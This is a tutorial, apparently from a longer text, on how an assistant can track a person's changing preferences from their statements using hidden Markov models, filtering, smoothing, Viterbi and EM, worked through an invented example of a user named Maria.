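# Learning a changing latent preference from a person's statements over time

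## What is a changing latent preference?

A latent preference is what a person wants at a given time. Others cannot observe it directly, so they have to infer it from what the person says and does. It changes when the person comes to want something different, which can happen without any announcement. Anyone who acts for another person over weeks or years, whether a secretary, a doctor or a piece of software, commonly faces the problem of tracking such changes. Economists use the term "principal" for someone whom another person or system acts for. Statisticians have methods for estimating a hidden condition from a series of imperfect signs, and a person's remarks about what they want can serve as such signs.

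Maria, an invented principal, has an assistant. Each week she tells it something that bears on whether it should ask her before acting. In the first week she tells it to check with her before it sends anything, and in the second she asks to see a booking before it goes through. In the third she says "just book it". In the fourth she remarks that it has been a busy month, and in the fifth she tells the assistant to get on with things. An observer who codes these statements gets the series "ask", "ask", "go ahead", "neutral", "go ahead". Has Maria changed her mind, and if so, when?

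Maria's five statements fit several histories. The most obvious is that she changed her mind between the second week and the third. But she may have wanted to be asked all along, and spoken loosely in weeks three and five because she was in a hurry. She may have been happy for the assistant to go ahead from the start, and sounded more cautious at first than she felt. Or the remark in week three may not have reflected what she wanted, and the real change came just before week five. An observer can only judge how probable each history is, which depends on how often Maria changes her mind and how often she says something other than what she wants.

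### Values, preferences and statements

Maria's underlying values, her latent preference and her statements are distinct. Her underlying values are the more lasting standards by which she would judge her own preferences on reflection. Suppose she cares that no mistakes go out under her name and that she has time for her own work. Her latent preference this week, to be asked or not, follows from those values and what she believes about the assistant. A statement is anything she says or writes that bears on what she wants, from a direct instruction to a passing remark.

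The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006), in its entry *Preferences*, defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone prefers one thing to another. Maria's wish to be asked fits this definition, but her concern for accuracy doesn't, because it ranks nothing until there is a choice to apply it to. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value but not the value itself. That evidence is ambiguous because, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues, preferences bundle values with other signals. Maria's wish to be asked could come from conscientiousness, distrust of the assistant or habit.

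Any of the three can change while the other two stay the same. For example, suppose that in week three she says "just book it" because she has a train to catch, but she still usually wants to be asked. Only her statement has changed.

Only her latent preference changes if two weeks of faultless bookings persuade her that being asked is a waste of time, but she hasn't yet said so. Her standing instruction is still "ask", and her values haven't changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models keep up with a user's preferences, is built around this case. One of its invented users prefers Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but never restates her preference, so her most recent explicit statement of it is out of date.

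A change in Maria's values alone is the hardest to notice. She might at first want the assistant to ask her before acting because asking catches errors, and later because she has come to think that she ought to make her own decisions. She would still want and say the same thing, so the change would appear only in a new situation. For instance, if the assistant stopped making errors, her earlier values would lead her to let it act without asking, but her later values would not.

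Some economists would object to the middle layer. Behaviourists hold that talk of preferences only redescribes behaviour, so there is nothing behind Maria's conduct to infer. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are as real as electrons and other things scientists cannot observe directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position in between, on which a preference is real to the extent that the best explanations of behaviour need it. That position is enough here. If supposing a hidden preference makes Maria's later statements and choices easier to predict, we have reason to suppose one, whatever a preference turns out to be in the brain.

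A second objection grants that preferences exist but denies that they change. Stigler and Becker argued in 1977, as Li and colleagues summarise them, that tastes are stable and that apparent changes come from accumulated experience. On this account, Maria has always preferred accurate work with the least trouble, and has only learned that the assistant is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to think tastes do change: appetites shift with blood sugar, hormones and age, most people remember wanting different things as children, and the idea of refining one's taste makes little sense if tastes never change. The dispute matters little here, because Maria's latent preference is about what she wants the assistant to do this week, and that has changed whether she has new tastes or only new beliefs.

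### What people say and what they choose

A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from their choices. Suppose the assistant sends Maria each booking for approval and she approves every one within a second. She may still say "ask me first", but her quick approvals suggest that being asked does little for her. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences usually lean towards ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, whereas revealed preferences come from behaviour under real constraints and trade-offs.

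Economists have long relied on people's choices as evidence of their preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. Few economists went quite that far, but inferring preferences from choices remains influential.

Statements are useful evidence of a person's preferences for three reasons. First, they are plentiful. Maria says something relevant nearly every week, while she may face a real decision about the assistant's permissions twice a year. Second, statements can cover choices that nobody has made yet. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that revealed preferences give reliable information only about the choices people meet in real life. Maria can say in advance that the assistant must never sign a contract for her. Third, statements can include reasons, which a click on "approve" does not.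 When Maria says "Ask me, because you got the dates wrong last month", she ties her wish to a record of errors, which hints at when the wish might lapse.

Choices are not a fully reliable measure of preference either. People choose things that harm them, and people in poor circumstances may learn to want less than they could have, a problem that *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* raises against revealed preference in particular. This problem seems to apply to statements too, since someone who has stopped hoping for more will probably stop asking for it.

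First, statements are incomplete. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it, and the ticket may be nonrefundable. A statement can in principle be as precise as its author likes, but people find it hard to write a precise one.

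Ellis and Huang measured how hard it is for people to put their preferences into words. Their 267 subjects each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The subjects also made the new choices themselves so that the researchers could check the agents' predictions. An agent that had seen only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, while an agent that had only the written instructions predicted 71%. Seeing just two past choices was enough for an agent to match the accuracy of one with the instructions. The gap largely closed when an AI wrote the instructions instead, so the information can be put into words, but people have difficulty finding them.

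The average difference of three percentage points is small, and subjects varied: choices worked better for about half of them, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. The subjects were also poor judges of which would work better for them. More importantly, the whole session took 27 minutes on average, hardly long enough for anyone's attitude to risk to change, so the experiment shows how well people put a stable preference into words. Maria's preference may be changing, which is a further problem for her assistant.

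### Three simple rules

The assistant could trust Maria's latest statement, average all her statements, or learn her preference at the start and treat it as fixed. After five weeks, each of these simple rules gives a different answer.

| Week | Maria's statement | Trust the latest | Average them all | Treat as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "ask" | ask | ask | ask |
| 2 | "ask" | ask | ask | ask |
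| 3 | "go ahead" | go ahead | ask (two to one) | ask |
| 4 | neutral remark | go ahead (carried over) | ask (two to one) | ask |
| 5 | "go ahead" | go ahead | tie (two all) | ask |

An assistant that always trusts the latest statement may well be right by week five, but it switches too easily in week three, when it drops a two-week-old arrangement because of one remark Maria made when she had a train to catch. If she had said "ask" again in week four, the assistant would have switched straight back. It also can't be less sure in week three than in week five, and it can't detect a change that Maria has not yet put into words, as with the chief executive in HorizonBench.

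Averaging keeps a stray remark from misleading the assistant, but it ignores the order of the statements. Maria's series ends in a tie, and so would "ask", "go ahead", "ask", "go ahead", although the first looks like a change of mind and the second like indecision. The rule also responds more slowly as the record gets longer. After twenty weeks of "ask", Maria would have to say "go ahead" more than twenty times before the tally favored it. Li and colleagues counted how often their simulated users expressed old and new preferences after a change. The new preference came up more often in roughly two thirds of the histories, where a tally would have given the right answer. The old one came up more often in about a fifth. Because a language model wrote those conversations, the proportions are weak evidence of how often real people repeat themselves, but they show that a tally can point to the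 wrong preference even when the record contains the right one.

It is common in AI to treat a person's preference as fixed, or nearly so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing methods for making AI systems follow human preferences represent those preferences by a single, static reward function, one unchanging way of scoring outcomes. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes much the same criticism of how developers fine-tune language models. An assistant built this way would still interrupt Maria in week five, after she has twice told it not to. Carroll and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have come to question them.

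The early statement still has some merit. In another of their examples, a woman named Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order some. She clearly wants the food now, but whether the assistant should order it is a separate question. Even an assistant that knew her present wishes perfectly would have to decide which of her preferences deserves to be served.

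### Noise and change

Each rule makes an extreme assumption. Trusting the latest statement is right if people change their minds freely and always state their preferences accurately. Averaging is right if they never change their minds but sometimes misspeak. Holding to the first statement is right if they never change their minds and never misspeak.

People evidently do both, though how often is hard to say. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those preferences before and after. Of 470 such events, 17.5% came with a large shift, defined as two to five of the six ratings moving by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The share would have been 45.7% with a two-point threshold and 69.6% with a one-point threshold. Much of the movement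 at the low end is presumably noise, since a person can answer five in one survey and six in the next without wanting anything different. But a rating is itself a statement, so the ratings alone can't show which movements are noise and which are real changes. The calculation also leaves out events that participants cancelled, which might have shown how much ratings vary when nothing happens. Most participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so the exact figures may not apply to other people.

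The assistant needs a method that allows for both noise and change and weighs one against the other. A hidden Markov model does this by using one set of probabilities for how likely the latent preference is to change between statements, and another for how likely a person with a given preference is to make each kind of statement. The order of Maria's statements then matters, and a second "go ahead" can strengthen the evidence from the first.

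Some differences between people's statements and their preferences are not accidental, though the word "noise" suggests they are. Some statements are strategic, meaning that the speaker chooses them partly for their effect on the listener. Maria might say "go ahead" because a colleague is reading along and she does not want to look controlling. If the colleague reads along every week, collecting more statements will only make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

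Statements are also incomplete. "Just book it" covers a table for dinner, but it may not cover a payment of several thousand euros. The neutral remark in week four might mean that nothing has changed, or that Maria had other things on her mind. She may not have a settled preference about large payments until somebody asks, in which case the assistant has nothing to infer yet.

People also revise what they said. Suppose in week six Maria says she never meant the assistant to stop asking about money. She may be clarifying what she meant in week three, or she may have had a bad experience since then and be describing a new preference as if it were the old one. Either way, the assistant should change what it does from now on, but it should revise its belief about her past preference only if she is clarifying what she meant.

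## How does a hidden Markov model read a series of statements?

A hidden Markov model (HMM) has an unobserved state that changes step by step, and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. Leonard Baum and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, teach it with the story of a climatologist who has no weather records for one summer but has a man's diary of how many ice creams he ate each day. He ate more on hot days, so the climatologist can make a reasonable guess at the weather from the diary. Maria's latent preference corresponds to the weather, and her statements to the ice creams.

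Researchers also use HMMs to study what people are trying to do. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the methods for inferring test-takers' problem-solving strategies from logs of their clicks. Two people can reach the same wrong answer through different sequences of actions, one by following a systematic but mistaken plan and the other by clicking around with little effort.

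### A model of Maria

The model of Maria has two states. When she is "cautious", she wants the assistant to ask her before acting, and when she is "delegating", she wants it to act without asking. The initial probabilities are the probabilities of each state before she has said anything. The assistant has no evidence yet, so it sets both to 0.5.

Suppose that Maria keeps her preference from one week to the next with probability 0.9, and switches with probability 0.1. These are the transition probabilities. The emission probabilities give the chance of each kind of statement in each state:

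| Maria's state | "ask" | neutral | "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Delegating | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

She says the opposite of what she wants about one week in ten. These numbers are invented, and an observer would normally have to learn them from data. Someone also has to decide that "just book it" counts as "go ahead".

The model rests on two independence assumptions. The first, the Markov assumption, is that the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. For Maria, this means that what she will want next week depends on what she wants this week, not on what she wanted before or for how long. After three years of wanting to be asked, she is exactly as likely to change her mind next week as if she had started wanting it yesterday. Jurafsky and Martin call this a very strong assumption and compare it to forecasting tomorrow's weather from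 today's without looking at yesterday's.

Output independence is the assumption that each observation depends only on the state that produced it. Under this assumption, what Maria says this week depends on what she wants this week and on chance, but not on what she said last week or on anything that lasts from week to week, such as a colleague who always reads her statements.

Neither assumption is quite true of anyone, but together they make the calculation simple.

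### Estimating the preference as the statements arrive

Filtering means estimating the current state from the statements so far. It uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a state after a statement is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability that a person in that state would make the statement.

In week one Maria says "ask". Before that, each state had probability 0.5. A cautious Maria says "ask" with probability 0.6, and 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.30. A delegating Maria says it with probability 0.1, and 0.5 × 0.1 is 0.05. The two products add up to 0.35, so the assistant divides each by 0.35 to make them sum to one. The probability that Maria is delegating is now 0.05 / 0.35, or about 0.14.

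In week two, the assistant first has to account for the chance that Maria may have changed her mind since week one. She could be delegating now because she was already delegating and stayed that way (0.14 × 0.9), or because she was cautious and switched (0.86 × 0.1). Adding these raises the probability that she is delegating from 0.14 to 0.21 before she says anything. Then she says "ask" again, which is six times as likely from a cautious Maria, and the probability that she is delegating falls to 0.04.

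In week three she says "go ahead". The chance of an unannounced change had already raised the probability of delegating from 0.04 to 0.135. Multiplying by the emission probabilities gives 0.135 × 0.6 = 0.081 for delegating and 0.865 × 0.1 = 0.087 for cautious. Dividing 0.081 by the sum of the two gives a 0.48 probability of delegating.

The neutral remark in week four is equally likely from either state, so it provides no evidence. The estimate rises from 0.48 to 0.49 only because Maria might have switched in either direction. In week five she says "go ahead" again. This time the assistant starts from nearly even odds instead of from 0.13, so the same words bring the probability to 0.85.

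This procedure is the forward algorithm. In general notation, each week's calculation is

αₜ(j) = Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) · aᵢⱼ · bⱼ(oₜ)

Here αₜ(j) is the probability that Maria makes all the statements up to week t and is in state j that week. The transition probability from state i to state j is aᵢⱼ, and bⱼ(oₜ) is the probability that a person in state j makes week t's statement. The sum runs over the states she could have been in the week before. Dividing each αₜ(j) by the total of αₜ over all states gives the filtered probabilities.

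The algorithm spares the assistant from listing every possible history of Maria's preference. There are 2⁵ = 32 histories over five weeks, few enough to list, but 2⁵², about 4.5 quadrillion, over a year. Under the Markov assumption, two numbers, one for each state, summarize everything about the past that matters for the future.

### Looking back

Smoothing means estimating the state at a given time from the whole series, including later statements. The forward pass has already dealt with the earlier ones. A backward pass now starts from the last week and works out, for each earlier week, how likely each state makes everything Maria said afterwards:

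βₜ(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · bⱼ(oₜ₊₁) · βₜ₊₁(j)

For week four, the only later statement is the "go ahead" in week five. If Maria was cautious in week four, she either stayed cautious and said it anyway (0.9 × 0.1) or switched to delegating and said it (0.1 × 0.6), so the probability of the "go ahead" is 0.15. If she was delegating in week four, the same calculation gives 0.55. The assistant multiplies the filtered probabilities for week four by these numbers and rescales the results, which raises the probability that she was delegating from 0.49 to 0.78.

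One step further back, the backward values are 0.057 for cautious and 0.153 for delegating. They raise the probability for week three from 0.48 to 0.72. The full results are as follows, where each figure is the probability that Maria is delegating:

| Week | Statement | Before the statement | Filtered | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "ask" | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | "ask" | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
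| 3 | "go ahead" | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 4 | neutral | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 5 | "go ahead" | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The filtered and smoothed values agree in week five because there are no later statements to add. They nearly agree in week one because the effects of the later statements almost cancel out that far back. The "ask" in week two suggests that Maria was cautious at the start, while the two "go ahead"s after it suggest that she wasn't.

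The estimate for week three goes from undecided to fairly probable. Suppose for simplicity that Maria was certainly cautious in week two. When she says "go ahead" a week later, she may have changed her mind and said so (probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06), or she may still be cautious and have misspoken (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). A slip is somewhat more likely under this assumption, but the small chance that she was already delegating in week two makes the two explanations almost equally likely.

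By week five, it seems less likely that she misspoke in week three, because that would require either a second slip or a real change that happened to follow a slip. If she changed her mind in week three, both "go ahead"s are expected. The estimate for week three rises from 0.48 to 0.72 entirely because of what she said in week five. The neutral remark in week four did not affect it.

An assistant that has to make the booking in week three can't use any of this. It has only the filtered 0.48, and what it should do depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If booking against Maria's wishes is four times as bad as asking her an unnecessary question, the assistant should book without asking only when the probability that she is delegating is above 0.8. So it should ask in weeks three and four, and stop asking in week five.

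In hindsight, the question in week three was probably unnecessary, but asking it was the right decision given what the assistant knew at the time. Judging a record of such decisions by the smoothed estimates makes the assistant look slow to learn, because those estimates use evidence that wasn't available when the assistant decided. If the booking can wait, the assistant can also hold it until Maria says something else, or ask whether she meant just this booking or all of them.

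### The most probable history

The smoothed values estimate each week separately. If an observer wants a single account of the whole period, such as "she changed her mind in week three", the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states. The algorithm is named after Andrew Viterbi, who described it in a 1967 paper, but Jurafsky and Martin list researchers in several other fields who discovered versions of it independently, including molecular biologists comparing proteins.

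The Viterbi algorithm works like the forward algorithm but takes a maximum instead of a sum. For each state in each week, it keeps only the most probable route to that state and records which state came before. At the end, it picks the more probable final state and follows the recorded states back to the first week.

For Maria, the result is cautious in weeks one and two and delegating from week three on. If the series had stopped at week three or four, the most probable single history would have been that she was cautious throughout. The second "go ahead", in week five, changes the algorithm's answer to delegating for weeks three through five.

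The most probable history is still not very probable. Dividing its probability by that of all 32 histories together gives 0.47:

| History of Maria's preference | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cautious, then delegating from week 3 | 0.47 |
| Cautious throughout | 0.12 |
| Delegating throughout | 0.12 |
| Cautious, then delegating from week 2 | 0.08 |
| Cautious, then delegating from week 4 | 0.08 |
| Cautious, then delegating from week 5 | 0.08 |
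| The other 26 histories together | 0.05 |

The obvious reading of Maria's statements is that she changed her mind between week two and week three. This is about four times as probable as either account in which she never changed it, but its probability is still slightly below one half. Vaguer claims are more probable. The probability that she made one lasting change from cautious to delegating, at any date, is 0.71, and the probability that she is delegating now is 0.85. An assistant that kept only the Viterbi path would wrongly treat the date of the change as settled.

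The Viterbi path is useful for estimating when a preference changed. In *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models for Sequential Recommendation Tasks*, Eskandanian and Mobasher (2018) used it to find when a listener's taste in music changes, so that a recommender could rely on what the listener had played since. They fitted an HMM to sequences of albums from Spotify playlists and computed the Viterbi path for each sequence. If the path switched states more than once, they chose the switch with the highest product of transition and emission probabilities.

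Researchers can check a detected date only if they know when the change really happened, and data on people's preferences don't include that. Eskandanian and Mobasher therefore created changes at known points by joining stretches of two randomly chosen playlists, then checked how close the model's change point came to the join. A join between two unrelated playlists is probably more abrupt than a change in one person's taste, so success on this test would show that the method can find a sharp break but would be weaker evidence that it can date a gradual one. The data were also music choices rather than remarks, which can be loose or insincere.

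### How readily the model infers a change

Most of Maria's results depend on the assumption that she keeps her preference each week with probability 0.9. On that assumption a preference lasts ten weeks on average. Changing this number, and leaving everything else alone, changes the filtered probability that she is delegating:

| Probability of keeping her preference | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
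| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The ends of this table correspond to two of the simple rules from Maria's first five weeks. If she never changes her mind, the order of her statements can't matter, so the model only counts them. Two "ask"s and two "go ahead"s give exactly 0.50, the same tie that averaging produced. If she is as likely to switch as to stay, last week's preference doesn't help predict this week's, so only the latest statement matters. This is close to the rule of trusting the latest statement, except that a neutral remark returns the estimate to 0.50 instead of leaving it unchanged.

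Between these extremes, the higher the number, the more contrary evidence the assistant needs before it accepts that Maria has changed. At 0.99, it would need more than two "go ahead"s to pass a threshold of 0.8, while at 0.7 it comes close after one. A person who rethinks their arrangements every month needs a lower value than one who hasn't changed them in years, and the same person may hold some preferences much longer than others. The two states may also differ in stability. A single bad booking might make a delegating Maria cautious again, while it might take months of good ones to make a cautious Maria delegate.

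The same number also determines how quickly old statements lose influence. Suppose Maria had said "ask" twice and then made only neutral remarks for ten weeks. The probability that she is delegating would have risen from 0.04 to 0.45. This seems wrong for a standing instruction, which people normally expect to hold until they withdraw it.

One could raise the probability of staying, but the assistant would then be slower to notice real changes. I think it is better to change the emission probabilities, because Maria's neutral remarks are evidence about her preference when the assistant has been asking her permission every week. If she had stopped wanting that, she would probably have complained. Ten weeks without a complaint are therefore evidence that she is still cautious, and the model could represent this by making neutral remarks more likely when the assistant is already doing what she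 wants.

### Where the assumptions fail for speech

When people repeat themselves, the model can overcount the evidence. Suppose that in week three Maria writes "just book it", then "honestly, just book it", then "book it!" within ten minutes. If the assistant treats these as three independent observations, the probability that she is delegating rises to 0.97, compared with 0.48 after one such remark. But if she wrote all three only because she was in a hurry to catch a train, together they provide little more evidence than one. The assumption of output independence rules out such a shared cause. The simplest remedy is to count the whole exchange as one statement, although someone then has to decide where one statement ends and the next begins.

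People also remember what they said and try to appear consistent. After telling the assistant twice to check with her, Maria may say it a third time partly out of habit or to avoid seeming indecisive. Suppose that half the time she repeats last week's statement, and otherwise speaks as in the original model. A cautious Maria who said "ask" last week now says it again with probability 0.8 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), and a delegating Maria does so with probability 0.55 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The second "ask" is now weak evidence of caution, because it is only about one and a half times as likely from a cautious Maria as from a delegating one, compared with six times in the original model.

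Maria can't have said "go ahead" in week three out of habit, because it differs from what she said before, so it is still six times as likely if she wants to delegate as if she doesn't. An assistant that allows for her habit would put the probability that she wants to delegate at 0.16 in week two and 0.64 in week three, compared with 0.04 and 0.48 in the original model. If Maria tends to repeat herself, an assistant that ignores this will be too sure of her old preference and too slow to notice the new one.

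The Markov assumption also leaves out how long Maria has held a preference and what she preferred before. She is probably less likely to give up a preference she has held for years than one she adopted last week, and after a brief experiment with delegating she may well go back to what she was used to. A modeller can allow for this by splitting the states, for example into "newly delegating" and "settled in delegating", and giving "newly delegating" a higher probability of switching back. What she wants next week still depends only on the current state, which now includes some of her history.

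Retractions are harder for the model to handle, because they are statements about earlier statements. Suppose again that in week six Maria says she never meant the assistant to stop asking. The model has no category for retractions, so the assistant would record another "ask". The filtered probability that she is delegating falls from 0.85 to 0.37, and the smoothed probability for week three falls from 0.72 to 0.56. The revision to week three is in the right direction, but the model would make the same revision if she had said "I was happy with it until yesterday, but please ask from now on", which should make the assistant more confident that she was delegating in week three.

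A modeller could add a category for retractions, or let each statement depend on the one before, but each such change adds numbers to estimate. With two states and three kinds of statement, the emission table has four free numbers, because each row must sum to one. If each statement also depends on the previous one, there are twelve. A person who says something relevant about once a week produces only about fifty statements in a year, which is not much data for estimating twelve numbers.

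## How are the model's probabilities learned when the preference is never observed?

The transition and emission probabilities in Maria's model were invented. If the assistant knew what she had wanted each week, it could replace them with proportions calculated from those weeks. Suppose she had been cautious for fifty weeks and had switched to delegating after five of them. The transition probability would be 5/50, or 0.1, and a count of what she said in those fifty weeks would give the emission probabilities. But the assistant never sees her preference, and to infer which weeks she was cautious, it needs the probabilities it is trying to learn.

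The hidden states and the probabilities must each be estimated from the other, so expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the probabilities. The expectation step (E-step) uses the guessed probabilities to estimate the hidden states. The maximisation step (M-step) treats those estimates as observations and computes new probabilities from them. The two steps repeat until the probabilities stop changing. Leonard Baum and three colleagues published the version for hidden Markov models, known as the Baum–Welch algorithm, in 1970. Dempster, Laird and Rubin named the general method in 1977.

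### The two steps

The E-step runs the forward and backward passes from the smoothing calculation and combines them into two sets of probabilities:

γₜ(i) = αₜ(i) · βₜ(i) / P(O)

ξₜ(i, j) = αₜ(i) · aᵢⱼ · bⱼ(oₜ₊₁) · βₜ₊₁(j) / P(O)

The first, γₜ(i), is the smoothed probability that Maria was in state i in week t. The second, ξₜ(i, j), is the probability that she was in state i in week t and state j the week after. P(O), the likelihood, is the probability of her whole series of statements under the current numbers.

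In the M-step, these probabilities serve as fractional counts. A week in which Maria was cautious with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a cautious week. The new transition probability is the expected number of moves from i to j, divided by the expected number of weeks in i that had a following week:

new aᵢⱼ = Σₜ ξₜ(i, j) / Σₜ γₜ(i), with both sums running from the first week to the last but one

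The new emission probability is the share of her expected weeks in state j in which she made statement k:

new bⱼ(k) = Σ γₜ(j) over the weeks when she said k / Σ γₜ(j) over all weeks

The new initial probabilities are simply γ₁(i).

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood. Write θ for the old numbers, θ′ for the new ones and S for a complete history of Maria's preference. Then

log P(O | θ′) − log P(O | θ) ≥ Σₛ P(S | O, θ) · log [ P(O, S | θ′) / P(O, S | θ) ]

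The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The right side is the average improvement over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities under the old numbers. The M-step chooses θ′ to maximize this average. Keeping the old numbers would make it zero, so the maximum is at least zero. The left side is at least as large as the right, so the likelihood can't decrease.

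### One round on Maria's statements

The smoothed probabilities that Maria was cautious were 0.86, 0.79, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.15. The first four add up to 2.16 expected cautious weeks. The fifth doesn't count towards the transitions because nobody has seen what followed it.

A switch to delegating is most likely between weeks two and three. For that gap, α₂ for cautious is 0.165 and β₃ for delegating is 0.153, so the numerator of ξ is 0.165 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.153 = 0.00151. Dividing by P(O), which is 0.00299, gives 0.51. The other three gaps between weeks contribute 0.08, 0.08 and 0.09, bringing the total to 0.76 expected switches. Dividing that by the 2.16 expected cautious weeks gives a new probability of about 0.35 for moving from cautious to delegating. Expected switches back to cautious total only 0.05 over 1.84 expected delegating weeks, so that probability falls to about 0.03.

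| | Guess | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts cautious | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Cautious to delegating | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Delegating to cautious | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Cautious: "ask" / neutral / "go ahead" | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.72 / 0.10 / 0.19 | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Delegating: "ask" / neutral / "go ahead" | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.13 / 0.29 / 0.58 | 0.00 / 0.33 / 0.67 |
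| Probability of her five statements | 0.0030 | 0.0150 | 0.0370 |

After one round, Maria's statements are five times as probable under the model. Filtering again with the new numbers raises the probability that she was delegating from 0.48 to 0.69 in week three, and from 0.49 to 0.91 in week four. The jump in week four is suspicious, because she only remarked that week that it had been a busy month. In the original model, a neutral remark was no evidence either way. Now it is three times as likely when she is delegating as when she is not, only because her single neutral remark fell in a week when she was probably delegating.

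Further rounds make this worse. In the last column, Maria always says "ask" when she is cautious and never when she is delegating, and once she starts delegating she never becomes cautious again. If she asked to see a booking in week six, the model would give that statement a probability of zero.

### Why one person's record is rarely enough

This is overfitting, because the fitted values reflect chance details of Maria's five statements rather than lasting facts about her. The model has seven free parameters, more than the number of statements. The estimate of 0.35 is based on an estimated 0.75 switches in about two weeks.

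The usual remedy is more data, either from many people or from a longer record. To pool people, the observer runs the E-step on each person separately, adds up the expected counts across people, and only then divides. In *A Dynamic State-Space Model of Coded Political Texts*, Elff estimated political parties' positions from 3,334 election platforms by 840 parties. With about four platforms per party, most parties had a shorter record than Maria's, but together their platforms contained more than 150,000 coded sentences.

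Pooling assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities. A blunt person and a polite one may mean very different things by "go ahead", and an assistant that has learned from both will misread both. A compromise is to share only some of the probabilities. *Learning Hidden Markov Models from Pairwise Co-occurrences with Application to Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2018) models documents as HMMs with the same emission probabilities, so that a topic produces the same mix of words in every document. An assistant could likewise assume that cautious people talk alike but change their minds at different rates.

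A long record of one person avoids this problem, but Maria may speak differently after three years with the assistant than she did at first. A long record is also slow to process. Huang and colleagues note that an HMM needs a long record to be learned accurately, that each round of EM takes more work as the record grows, and that EM takes many rounds. This matters for millions of words but hardly at all for weekly remarks.

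### Starting values and labels

EM raises the likelihood step by step from its starting numbers, and it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the numbers raises the likelihood but a quite different set of numbers might. Even Maria's five statements have several local optima. In one, she changes state every week. In weeks one, three and five, she is in a state where she says "ask" a third of the time and "go ahead" otherwise. In weeks two and four, she is in a state where she says "ask" or something neutral with equal probability. This gives her statements a probability of 1/27, or 0.037, the same as in the last column of the table. If EM starts close to these numbers, it will settle there. Nobody would describe these two states as wanting to be asked and not wanting to be asked, but we can't use the likelihood to choose between the two solutions because it is the same for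 both.

Researchers usually run EM from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. The lecture slides *EM Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2018) reproduce a 2007 experiment in which Johnson fitted HMMs to a large body of text to see whether the hidden states would match parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. He ran EM ten times for 1,000 rounds, and each run took about two and a half days. Final accuracy ranged from 38% to 45%, depending on the starting point. Accuracy also tended to fall after the first few rounds and recover only after about a hundred, even though the likelihood rose throughout. Similarly, a model could fit a person's statements better while inferring their preference less accurately.

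The names of the states are arbitrary too. If the observer swaps "cautious" and "delegating" everywhere in the model, along with their probabilities, every series of statements remains as probable as before. A model with r states has r! such relabellings, so Maria's model has two and a model with five states has 120. This is harmless if someone checks the emission probabilities afterwards and names each state by the statement it mostly produces, such as "ask". Starting from a sensible guess, as Maria's assistant did, usually keeps the names with the intended states.

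The two states need to start with different emission probabilities. If the assistant had given both the same ones and kept the even odds and the equal chances of switching, every week would have counted as half cautious and half delegating. After one round, both states would give "ask" a probability of 40%, "go ahead" 40% and something neutral 20%, and further rounds would never separate them.

### How many states?

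Two states were an assumption. Maria might have a third, in which she wants to be asked about money but not about meetings. Adding states can't make the best achievable likelihood worse, so the likelihood alone will always favour more of them. Two common criteria charge a price for each free number. With L for the highest likelihood, p for the number of free numbers and n for the number of observations, they are

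AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p · log n

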